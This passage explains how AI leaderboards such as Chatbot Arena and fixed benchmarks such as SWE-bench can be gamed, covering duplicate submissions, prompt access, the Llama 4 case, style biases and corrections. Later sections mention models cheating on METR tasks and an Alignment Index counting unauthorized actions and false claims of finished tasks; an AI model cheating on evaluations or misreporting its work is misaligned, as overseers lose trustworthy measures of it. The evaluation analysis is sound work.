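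Publishing every result would not remove the advantage completely. Hays and colleagues proved that a company can gain by openly submitting copies of the same model, since each copy is another chance at first place. This is true even if every voter behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Their solution is to make companies rank their own models. Suppose a company submits copies A and B and ranks A first. If A gets the higher rating, both ratings stand, but if B does, both copies get A's lower rating. The company's best rating is always A's, so B doesn't provide a second chance. The company has to rank the copies without knowing the votes, because otherwise it could put the luckier one first. When its models do differ, an accurate ranking also corrects some of the errors in the votes.

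### Access to prompts and votes

Companies can also prepare for Arena by studying what its visitors ask. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, and companies with more models on the site receive more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

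Past prompts are useful because some of them recur. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena discards about 10% of all votes to limit the influence of the most common prompts, using a filter it strengthened in July 2025.

To see how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

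| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as the judge, so these gains are not gains in an Arena rating. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to do much better on prompts like Arena's without doing better on a different kind of test. It doesn't show that the improvement was worthless, since people asked those questions and MMLU doesn't measure how well a model answers them.

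### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick after entering an "experimental" version on Arena. The experimental version ranked near the top, but the downloadable version later ranked much lower.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organizers wrote that Meta should have made it clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their rules. A company that gives Arena's users early access to a model must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, the model comes off the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

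The experimental version's rating was misleading because people couldn't download that version. Luck can't explain this case, and more votes would only have confirmed the rating. A company could get a misleading score on a fixed test in the same way, by submitting a version trained specially for it.

### Lists, bold text and long answers

Meta could customize a model for Arena because voters have preferences that a company can learn. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in about 50,000 Arena votes and about 170,000 comparisons by GPT-4 from another leaderboard, AlpacaEval.

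| | Arena voters: winning answers | Arena voters: losing answers | GPT-4: winning answers | GPT-4: losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contain a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contain bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contain an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Arena's voters tended to pick longer answers with lists and bold text, but Zhang and colleagues found that only GPT-4 favored emojis. These patterns don't prove that formatting wins votes, because better models may also use more of it. The researchers ran a stricter test on GPT-4, but not on people, using pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.8% of the time, counting ties as half.

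Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena tries to remove the effect of style from its ratings. They add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + γ × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B))

The votes determine γ, which measures how much voters favor length. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B with answers three times as long. The length term is then (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of A's log-odds lead of about 0.41. The remaining 0.16 means A would win about 54% of the time if their answers were equally long.

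The full correction also counts headings, lists and pieces of bold text, but Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. When they introduced the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The correction can remove too much, because the formula treats length that comes from explaining each step of a calculation the same as padding. It may also remove too little, because it covers only the features that Arena counts. None of them measures a confident tone, for example, and Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting answers to sound assertive moved weak models up a ranking based on a language model's comparisons. Once companies know which features Arena corrects for, they have a reason to try others.

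A similar method can correct for other preferences. In March 2026, Arena started turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula before counting the votes in May. People can also try to rig the votes directly. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

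### Fixed tests under the same pressure

Fixed tests avoid most of these problems when a program checks the answers, but companies can still do well on them for the wrong reasons. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model 500 issues reported in real software projects. The model changes the code to try to fix each issue, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The share of issues it fixes is an absolute score.

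In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

Leaked answers and faulty tests can make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a function to have a name that isn't in the problem description. A good programmer would probably fail, but a model that had memorized the original solution would pass. If all 82 faulty problems were like this, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a worse one who had seen the answers could get a higher absolute score.

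A newer test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI also reported problems in 2026 with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

Even a score in hours can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

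Comparing models wouldn't have removed the choice of whether to count cheating as success. If it counts, a model that cheats also beats models that don't on the same tasks. People voting on the results might not notice the cheating, since they often see only the finished work.

### When the prompts and rivals change

A score of 60% on a fixed benchmark means the same thing every year, as long as the questions stay secret and the tests work. But an Arena rating depends on what visitors ask and which other models are on the site, and both have changed a great deal. Prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. By the time of Singh and colleagues' study, Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models.

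Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when the mix of tasks and the set of models both change. Four models competed on two kinds of task, and the second kind gradually became more common. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. If D left halfway through, its record came mostly from the first kind, so D ranked too low and B too high. The order of the remaining models was wrong too.

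Arena now gives less weight to the matchups that occur most often. According to its rules, this keeps ratings unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on prompts that people began writing after it was removed.

### Using votes and fixed standards together

Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models on the site as references. If voters become stricter, they should reject the references more often, and Arena could subtract that increase from every other model's results. The researchers tested this by using votes on some models to correct the votes on others. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in an unchanged model's share of "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. This would make it possible to use absolute verdicts from different years, unless the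 references all fail in some way that voters have only just begun to notice.

To make votes more informative, Arena also introduced a leaderboard in November 2025 that uses only the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts, on which models are easier to tell apart.

Arena's largest change came in June 2026 with Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Besides votes, it records what happens during real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or make the model try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorized actions, attribute things falsely or wrongly claim to have finished a task. These measures count specific events in new tasks from users. They have no answer key to leak, and a failure counts even if every other model fails too.

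Arena has already had to correct two of these scores. One measured whether a model fixed its mistakes after a user pointed them out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed them all could score well, while a model that made none got no credit. Since 30 September 2026, the score has covered every response that Arena can judge, so a correct first response also counts.

The other measured how quickly models recovered from errors when using a command line, and it also gave no credit for avoiding errors. Arena replaced it on 12 October with the number of failures per command. The old version used simple rules to identify failures and sometimes counted a correct command as a mistake. The new one uses a language model to judge each command, so any bias in that model affects the score.
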